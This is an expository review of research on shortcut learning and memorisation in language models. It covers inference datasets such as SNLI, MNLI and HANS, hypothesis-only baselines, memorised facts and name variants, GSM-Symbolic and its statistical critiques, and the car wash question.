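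A model should follow the text in reading comprehension, but a system that searches the web may retrieve a false page, and a correct memory is then useful. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models, mostly from 2025, a false passage about a news event and measured how often they adopted its answer. One prompt told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge and to give the answer they believed. Another told them to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline.

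| False answer adopted (%) | Older events, own judgement | Older events, check the passage | Recent events, own judgement | Recent events, check the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

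The older events took place before the models' training data ended, and the recent ones afterwards. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10 per cent of the questions about recent events, so they had little learned information that could contradict a false report. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted most of the false passages about older events when they could use their own judgement.

The prompt that asked for a check made results worse on older events because it also told the models to answer from the passage. Lai and Huang separated the two instructions on a subset of recent events. Giving the passage priority increased the number of false answers, and adding the check reduced it again. A different prompt, which warned the models about misleading passages and told them to put their own knowledge first, restored 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the correct answers about older events that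 were lost with the checking prompt. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point.

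## Do inference models compare two sentences or react to single words?

In natural language inference, the label describes how two sentences relate, so a model that sees only one of them should have to guess. A model that does much better than guessing must be using something else, such as a word that often appears with one label or a memorised fact that makes the sentence true.

### How crowdworkers wrote the sentences

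Online workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI, the datasets used in most of this research. Each worker received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. SNLI's premises are captions of Flickr photographs, while MNLI's come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

Gururangan and colleagues found that workers wrote each kind of hypothesis in routine ways. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one (*dog* with *animal*, *guitar* with *instrument*), left out people's gender, or turned exact numbers into *some* or *at least*. For neutral hypotheses, they often added a modifier such as *tall* or *sad*, or a purpose. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its neutral hypothesis adds that she does so to help provide for her family. For contradictions, they used a negation, said the people were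 asleep or, because so many of the photographs showed dogs, mentioned a cat.

The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The sample answers about two dogs in a field included the words *animals* and *outdoors* and the purpose clause *to catch a stick*. Length is also a clue, since about half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

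### What a model can tell without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. At the same time, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone.

| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | MNLI, other kinds of text |
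|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Simple classifier, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Neural network, hypothesis only | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

No single word explains these scores. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of *Nobody* in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions, but such words are rare. None of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2 per cent of the contradictions. The models must be combining many cues, including common words that the z test shows are slightly associated with a particular label.

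Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six of them their model did better than always guessing the most common label. Grammar could also be a cue. One dataset, FN+, contains sentences in which words were automatically replaced, and bad replacements produced hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed, 88 per cent were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. The model may simply have learned to label ungrammatical sentences as not entailed.

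On another dataset, SPR, the model was right 86.6 per cent of the time without the premise, while the best published system had scored 80.6 per cent with it. Many of SPR's hypotheses state that something was sentient or physically existed. The model accepted that *experts* were sentient and rejected the same statement about *the campaign*, and both answers fit general knowledge about the world. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias from the link between *nobody* and contradiction. SPR is still a poor test of inference, because a model can answer most of it without the premise.

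### Does a model that sees both sentences use the cues?

A successful partial-input test doesn't show that a model trained on both sentences uses the cues, and Poliak and colleagues conclude only that the cues may help such models. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't, then tested three models trained on full pairs.

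| Accuracy (%) | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

(The MNLI columns cover the same kinds of text as in training.)

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, because most of their correct answers come from easy examples, which a classifier got right without seeing the premise. But two thirds of SNLI's examples are easy. They contribute 0.67 × 93.4 = 62.6 of DIIN's 86.5 points, or 72 per cent, which is not much more than their share of the test. A model that relied only on the classifier's cues would get almost every hard example wrong, as the classifier did. DIIN got 73 per cent of them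 right, so it must have been using the premise. Its 21-point gap between easy and hard examples is compatible with some use of the cues, but hard examples may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

Testing a model on a different dataset can help show whether it compares the two sentences. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) recommends this because a model can use the same cues to score well on a test set from the same source as its training data. However, a new dataset also differs in topic and style, and it may contain the same cues if its makers collected it in the same way.

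A more direct test changes a cue while keeping the correct answer the same. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added obviously true phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses of MNLI examples. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 per cent, and Gemini-Pro's from 76.2 to 53.1. Part of the drop is due to the strangeness of the text, since GPT-4 scored only 67.4 per cent when they instead added phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", five times over. The remaining 13-point difference suggests that the negation itself also lowered accuracy, although the two kinds of addition differ in length and position too.

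### HANS: familiar words in misleading arrangements

A third approach is to build a test in which the shortcut always gives the wrong answer on half of the examples. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this for shortcuts that depend on shared wording instead of single words. Their test set, HANS, covers three rules a model might follow:

1. Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
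2. Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
3. Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

These rules usually give the right answer in MNLI's training data, so training encourages a model to adopt them. Where the lexical overlap rule applies, it is right in 2,158 examples and wrong in 261. The subsequence rule is right in 1,274 examples and wrong in 72, so it is right about 95 per cent of the time, the same rate as the cue in the logistic example earlier. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can learn a separate rule for negation and keep the overlap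 rule.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They used only verbs that appear in MNLI's training set at least 50 times in each construction the test required. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the researchers counted answers of *neutral* and *contradiction* as non-entailment.

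| Accuracy (%) | DAM | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72 | 77 | 67 | 84 |
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 99 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Lexical overlap, not entailed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Constituent, entailed | 97 | 99 | 93 | 98 |
| Constituent, not entailed | 3 | 1 | 11 | 16 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in every row but the first. The four models, all trained on MNLI, labelled nearly every pair an entailment. For DAM this was unavoidable in the overlap examples, because it has no information about word order. BERT does have that information, but it still labelled every pair an entailment when the subject and object had changed places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

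The difficulty of the sentences can't explain such one-sided errors. Crowdworkers were right on 77 per cent of the non-entailed pairs and 75 per cent of the entailed ones, excluding the 105 of 200 participants who had failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent overall. BERT could represent the difference between entailed and non-entailed pairs, but little in MNLI had trained it to use that difference. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from the same templates to its training data, it scored 100 per cent on all six parts of HANS.

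### The argument task that BERT seemed to understand

The clearest case of cues explaining an entire result comes from a related task. A system gets a claim and a reason, and must choose which of two extra statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

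*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, reported that a language model did no better than guessing on the test set, and took this as a sign that looking at words and phrases was not enough. Two years later, BERT reached 77 per cent in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised, because the task requires knowledge about topics such as search engines and monopolies, and the training set had only 1,210 examples.

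They found that right and wrong warrants contained different words. To measure how useful a cue is, they defined its coverage ξ as the share of examples in which it occurs in exactly one of the two warrants, and its productivity π as the share of those examples in which that warrant is the right one. A program that follows the cue where it can and otherwise guesses has an expected accuracy of

πξ + 0.5(1 − ξ)

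The strongest single-word cue was *not*. It appeared in just one of the two warrants in 64 per cent of the whole dataset (ξ = 0.64), and that warrant was correct in 61 per cent of those cases (π = 0.61). Choosing the warrant with *not*, and guessing in the remaining cases, would score 57 per cent. On the test set alone, π was only 0.52 and the same rule would score about 51.5 per cent, so *not* alone explains very little of BERT's result. But when Niven and Kao gave BERT only the warrants, its best run reached 71 per cent, so it must have used other cues or combinations of them.

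They attributed the remaining six points to cues in the claims and reasons, because adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. This sum is not very convincing because it compares the best of 20 runs in each case, while the average scores fell.

Their balanced test is much stronger evidence. For every example, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the right one. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Both copies have the same reason and the same pair of warrants, so a model that ignores the claim chooses the same warrant twice and is right once. It therefore scores 50 per cent, whatever cues it uses. BERT, still trained on the original examples, averaged 50.4 per cent and reached 53 per cent in its best run.

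Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension, which seems right for this training set. Their result doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task from better data. Training on balanced data did raise its score above chance, although the researchers attribute that to cues formed by claims and warrants together.

### When the hypothesis is already known to be true

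Large language models prompted without fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI have less opportunity to learn crowdworkers' habits. But they can still answer without using the premise, because they may have learned in pretraining that the hypothesis is true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this resembles the behaviour of a hypothesis-only model but has a different cause.

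McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied this in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements in which premise and hypothesis share the same two entities and differ only in how they relate those entities. They kept only the pairs in which the inference works in one direction. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse doesn't hold, since a company can own something it built itself. To find out which hypotheses a model had memorised, they asked it whether each one was true, false or unknown, and called the ones it judged true "attested".

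They then replaced the relation between the two entities in the premise with a random one of a suitable kind. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The right answer was now almost always *no*. GPT-3.5 still answered *entailment* for 41.3 per cent of the attested hypotheses and 18.8 per cent of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratios for LLaMA and PaLM were 1.9 and 2.0. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered its rates to 39.0 and 17.6 per cent.

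In a manual check, 9.6 per cent of the new premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, which is too few to explain GPT-3.5's answers. Attested hypotheses could still differ from the others in other ways, for example by using more common verbs. Replacing the names tests this because the verbs stay the same. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference also holds for any other exporter and product. The researchers replaced the names with either placeholders such as *location X* or real names of the same type, taken from the rarest or most common 5 per cent in a large news collection.

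| Recall of entailed pairs (%) | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

Precision changed much less, so the main effect of the new names was that the models missed valid inferences. Recall was 6 to 11 points higher with rare names than with common ones. Some replacements produced bizarre sentences ("Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith"), which might lower any model's recall, but this doesn't explain the gap because the rare names gave equally odd sentences. McKenna and colleagues infer that the more text about an entity a model was trained on, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about that entity. Alternatively, models may be more likely to reject a false statement about Helsinki than one about a place that rarely appears in their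 training data. Under either explanation, the names affect an answer that should depend only on the verbs.

Memorisation does the most harm when it suggests the wrong label, as with the premise "Google owns YouTube" and the hypothesis "Google bought YouTube", which is true but not entailed. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when memorisation suggested the correct label and 10.8 when it suggested the wrong one. LLaMA scored 65.5 and 8.1, and PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5.

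The effect was less consistent on RTE-1, an older dataset with longer and more varied sentences. PaLM scored 87.1 when memory favoured the right answer and 83.4 when it favoured the wrong one. GPT-3.5 still did much worse in the second case, falling from 84.6 to 47.5. In a smaller test on Levy/Holt, GPT-4's F1 score fell from 85.1 to 67.6. Always answering *entailment* would give 70.3 and 62.0.

### Common verbs as a sign of entailment

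McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, which doesn't depend on remembering any particular statement. The models were more likely to answer *entailment* when the hypothesis had more common wording than the premise. The researchers tested this with random premises and placeholders for names, so that neither meaning nor memory could justify the answer. LLaMA answered *entailment* 1.6 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common wording as when the premise did. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

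This rule often works, because inferences tend to go from the specific to the general, as from *whisper* to *talk*, and general words are more common. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared pairs of verbs in the dictionary database WordNet and found that the more general verb was on average about three times as frequent as the more specific one.

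They also tested four newer open models before and after fine-tuning on inference data. The table shows the area under the curve, which is higher when a model ranks entailed pairs above the others.

| | Pairs that follow the pattern: before | after | Pairs that go against it: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
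| Mistral, 7 billion | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The gap before fine-tuning is ambiguous, since inferences from a common verb to a rarer one may be harder. Comparing each model before and after fine-tuning is more informative because the test pairs stay the same. The three smaller models gained 7 to 18 points on pairs that follow the frequency rule and changed by less than 3 on those that don't, so most of what they learned helped only where the rule was right. The training data made this likely, because the hypothesis verbs in its entailed pairs were nearly six times as frequent as the premise verbs. In MNLI, the difference is about 5 per cent.

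### What larger models changed

BERT still fails on HANS whenever researchers repeat the test. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding shortcuts, it scored 84.6 per cent on MNLI and 9.5 per cent on the lexical overlap pairs that are not entailed, though with large differences between runs. Larger models have done much better on those pairs. Yuan and colleagues tested several models on HANS examples, and their results for non-entailed pairs can stand beside BERT's from 2019:

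| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| The same Llama 2, three solved examples | 57.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 no longer had trouble with lexical overlap, although it was barely better than BERT on ordinary MNLI examples. It still accepted about a quarter of the false subsequence pairs. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on constituent pairs to 94.0 per cent but lowered it on subsequence pairs to 61.3 per cent.

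Three solved examples from MNLI made Llama 2 label almost every HANS pair an entailment. It can't have been giving that answer to everything, since it still scored 57.8 per cent on a balanced sample of MNLI. The smaller ChatGLM3 also got every non-entailed HANS pair wrong with solved examples, but it scored only 35.6 per cent on MNLI, about the same as guessing, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of shared wording.

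In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models rose with size on nearly every inference benchmark, including HANS. Leaked test data probably don't explain this, because they searched the training data of two comparison models for eight-token sequences from the tests and found almost none from HANS. They also read 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MNLI, and in every one the correct label was open to interpretation. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators agreed with the model. A few more points on MNLI would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

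*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 tended to be less accurate on datasets where the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. This is only a correlation, and those datasets also tended to have longer sentences.

New datasets don't automatically remove the cues either. Researchers now often have language models write the hypotheses, and *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested the effect. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so different language models seem to write in similar ways. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested its data with a program that chooses a label only by how many words the sentences share. The program's F1 was 57.0 before filtering, 54.1 on the filtered normal set and 39.7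 on the hard set.

Nobody appears to have repeated HANS or the attestation tests on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is Wang and Song's study of famous names, in which GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled gaps in a text with remembered facts, much as GPT-3.5 had accepted attested hypotheses. However, none of the three models in the study gave a remembered answer that contradicted the text.

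## What changes when the training data cover much of the web?

CoNLL-2003's training set has about 200,000 words, so anyone can search it to find out whether a test name is new. The pretraining text of a current language model is far larger and usually secret. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, an open model from a publicly funded German consortium. The model was trained on about 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a hundred million times as much text as CoNLL-2003's training set. Its developers list every source they used, which is unusual.

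Even a complete search of the training data wouldn't settle whether a model has seen a fact, because the fact can appear in other words, in another language, or with another name for the person it concerns. Exposure also becomes a matter of degree, since nearly every well-known name occurs somewhere on the web, some ten times and others ten million times.

Researchers therefore use several substitutes for an unseen test set. Where the training text is public, they count how often something occurs in it. They also write questions about events after a model's training ended, like the geopolitical crisis described earlier, but these questions lose their value once they are public and developers train the next model on newer text. Researchers can also use invented names, which rule out memory of the person but remove information a reader could legitimately use. Finally, they can change the names,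 numbers or wording of a well-known test while keeping the problem the same.

### Rare numbers and rare facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers occur in the Pile and tested the arithmetic of models trained on it. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but these models did better with numbers that appear more often in the Pile. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes the arithmetic easier, so the gap may overstate the effect of frequency.

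Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the entity in the question and the answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more of these documents. The researchers also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without some of the documents, and it did worse on the related questions. The documents therefore probably caused the higher accuracy, rather than just reflecting how well known the subject was.

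Two studies from 2026 found that a model can answer one question about a fact correctly and another question about the same fact incorrectly. This complicates many researchers' conclusion that models fail on rare facts because they never learned them.

### One fact under several names

A count for an entity adds up all its names, but a question normally uses only one. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of name matters. They used Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who types *NYT* to the article on *The New York Times*, to build pairs of questions about the same fact, one with the article's title and one with another name. A 12-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as *DJ*. When the question used *Jack Back* instead, one of his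 pseudonyms, the model answered *actor*.

The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 such pairs. The researchers tested 13 models, from one with 400 million parameters up to GPT-4o mini. In all of them, changing the name turned some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones. Differences in accents, capitals or punctuation did the least harm, common misspellings did more, and alternative names and abbreviations did the most, especially initials such as *NYT*. Larger models were often, but not always, more consistent than smaller ones of the same family.

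Some of these changes are probably luck. Pythia wrongly answered *baseball* when asked which sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered *soccer* when the question used his nickname, *Pepillo II*. Soccer is a reasonable guess for anyone with a Spanish nickname. A wrong answer about *Jack Back* may also mean that the model hasn't learned who he is, rather than that it has trouble retrieving a fact about him. In a separate test, Pythia was only modestly good at judging whether two names referred to the same entity.

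Nishida and colleagues then checked whether the count of the particular name or the count of the entity under all its names better predicts a right answer. Because the two counts rise and fall together, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure the link between one count and accuracy after removing what the other count explains, with 0 meaning no link.

| Partial correlation with accuracy | Article title: all names | Article title: this name | Other name: all names | Other name: this name |
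|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For article titles, the count of the title added nothing useful to the count of the entity under all its names. Text that uses the name Edson Arantes do Nascimento therefore seems to help a model answer questions about the same man under his usual name, *Pelé*. For less usual names, the count of the particular name also mattered, and in the largest OLMo 2 model it mattered more than the entity's total count.

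The correlations are small. The highest in the table accounts for only about 3 per cent of the remaining variation in accuracy, though one answer to one question is too noisy a measure for any correlation to be very high. The analysis covers only about one in seven combinations of fact and name, because the researchers dropped those with a count of zero. This was reasonable, because a count of zero is poor evidence that a name is unseen. For OLMo 2 they searched a random tenth of the documents, and a name that occurs in ten documents has a probability of 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, of being absent from such a sample.

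### Stored facts that a model fails to retrieve

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research (2026) tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't produce when asked. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, and wrote several tests for each.

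Two of the tests check for storage. The model gets the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and must either continue it or answer a question about what comes next. Four more tests check for recall without the passage. Two use different wordings of a question whose answer is the later item in the original text (where did Oasis first play?), and two do the same for the earlier item (who first played at the Boardwalk?). The model answers every question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one storage test, and as known if it passes all four recall tests.

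By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet the strongest models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could first write out intermediate steps, which developers call thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent in the one with 27 billion.

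The two rules are very unequal, however, and this alone would produce a gap. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing any test about a fact, independently of the others. Then

stored = 1 − 0.1² = 0.99

known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

A third of the facts would count as stored but not recalled, even though all six tests are equally easy for the model. In reality, a model that passes one test about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the rules must explain some of a gap this large but can't explain all of it.

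The same problem affects the result on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-read fifth. It recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the most-read pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the least-read. Calderon and colleagues infer that rare facts are now mostly a problem of recall. But in the simple calculation, lowering the chance of passing each test from 97 to 90 per cent would reduce the stored share by only 1 point and the known share by 23 points.

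Comparisons between matching tests avoid this difficulty. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text and 74 per cent in the reverse direction. In multiple-choice versions, the reverse questions were no harder, so models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. When models built for thinking used it, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall without thinking, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. These results support the distinction between storage and recall better than the headline figures do. They apply to Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training, and the figures for more obscure sources could be much lower.

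The researchers also compared questions worded like the original text with more natural ones, and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. The two studies changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the results on names. Rewording a question may leave its names unchanged, while using *Jack Back* removes the question's only link to David Guetta. The Google test also compared overall distributions of scores, so it wouldn't detect changes in individual answers that cancelled each other out.

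### Drug names and school arithmetic

If recall depends on the name, a test that uses only one name for each thing may overstate what a model can do. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in medicine in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. A drug can have a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and paracetamol, and an exam question has the same answer with either. The researchers swapped the names in two sets of medical exam questions, and models' scores fell by 1 to 10 per cent. They also found test questions in widely used pretraining collections, so a model could lose points because it had memorised the original question or because it had learned less about the drug under its other name. Either problem would matter to a patient who asks about a medicine by the name on the box.

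The best-known test of this kind uses arithmetic. GSM8K contains over 8,000 school arithmetic word problems, and most developers of language models have reported scores on it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils" might become "Omar buys 7 boxes of 9 pencils", with the answer recalculated. The resulting 5,000 questions need the same steps as the originals.

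GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on grade-school maths questions and on variants with different names and numbers. Twenty-one models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Changing only the names had little effect on most models' scores, and changing the numbers had more. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65 per cent. The paper concludes that the models don't reason logically but imitate the steps of solutions in their training data.

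The results for names and numbers are harder to interpret than they look. Replacing a name leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that has memorised the question and its answer will still be right. Replacing label names with letters in the name-recognition study had the same weakness. Replacing the numbers is a better test of memory because it makes a memorised answer wrong, but it can also make the arithmetic harder.

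Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised how much a model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 variants. For one version of Google's Gemma 2, the worst and best sets were more than 12 points apart. But the score of any model that makes mistakes will vary between sets. If a model has a 0.8 probability of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will be about 18 points apart on average. The range is smaller if some questions are easy and others hard. A spread of 12 points is therefore about what we would expect at that error rate, though a person who fully understood the method would vary less.

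### The statistical objections

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again. They point out that the 5,000 variants aren't 5,000 independent questions, because 50 versions of one hard problem will tend to be hard together. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a*ᵢ + *b* × *v*

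Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, *a*ᵢ is how easy template *i* is, and *v* is 0 for the original question and 1 for a variant. If *b* is negative, the model does worse on variants of the same problem. To see how certain each estimate was, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time with templates redrawn at random from the original 100. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant difference.

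They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them in a similar range. To allow for this, they added the logarithms (to base 10) of all the whole numbers in a question. For 4 and 6 the sum is about 1.4, and for 40 and 60 it is about 3.4, so each extra digit adds 1. When they included this measure, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also tried four other formats for the solved examples in the prompt, two of which had the model write a short program instead of doing the sums itself. Five of the eight models showed no significant difference in any of these formats.

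These are good objections to the claim that all language models fail in the same way, but they don't show that the other 12 models had no difficulty with variants. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 80 right could easily have got 76 or 84 on other questions of the same kind, so a real drop of a few points would often go undetected.

Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals. This would happen by chance only about once in 2,200 times if the models' results were independent, but they are not, because all the models answered the same 100 questions. If the originals happen to contain easier numbers, every model benefits, whether or not it has seen the questions before.

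An experiment that altered models' internal activity gives some support to the idea that memory helps with the original GSM8K questions. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) describes a pattern of activity associated with reasoning, which the researchers could strengthen or weaken while a model was answering. Strengthening it improved all four models on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Weakening it did more harm on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a slight weakening even raised scores a little. This is what we would expect if the models answered some GSM8K questions from memory. However, the larger numbers in the GSM-Symbolic variants could also make them more sensitive to any interference, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

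GSM-Symbolic is now an old test. Even in 2024, GPT-4o did almost as well on the variants as on the originals, and Długosz and colleagues retested only models from that study. There seem to be few results for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, probably because school arithmetic no longer distinguishes them. The closest recent evidence comes from the *MemoReason* study, where invented names did little or no harm. Changing names alone evidently does not seriously hinder current models when the text contains all the information they need.

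### Walking to the car wash

Newer models have more trouble when a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer and the text does not say why it is wrong. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and in a follow-up test only 5 of 53 models were right every time.

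The mistake comes from the rule that one walks short distances, which is correct for almost every such question on the web. This rule fits the definition of a shortcut, although it comes from ordinary text rather than from the habits of benchmark writers. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the rule by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly seven open models preferred *walk* to *drive*. They repeated the measurements for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

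A model that understood the problem would prefer driving to the car wash at any distance. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop. The need for the car only moved the whole curve towards driving. Six of the seven recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh gave the right answer because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

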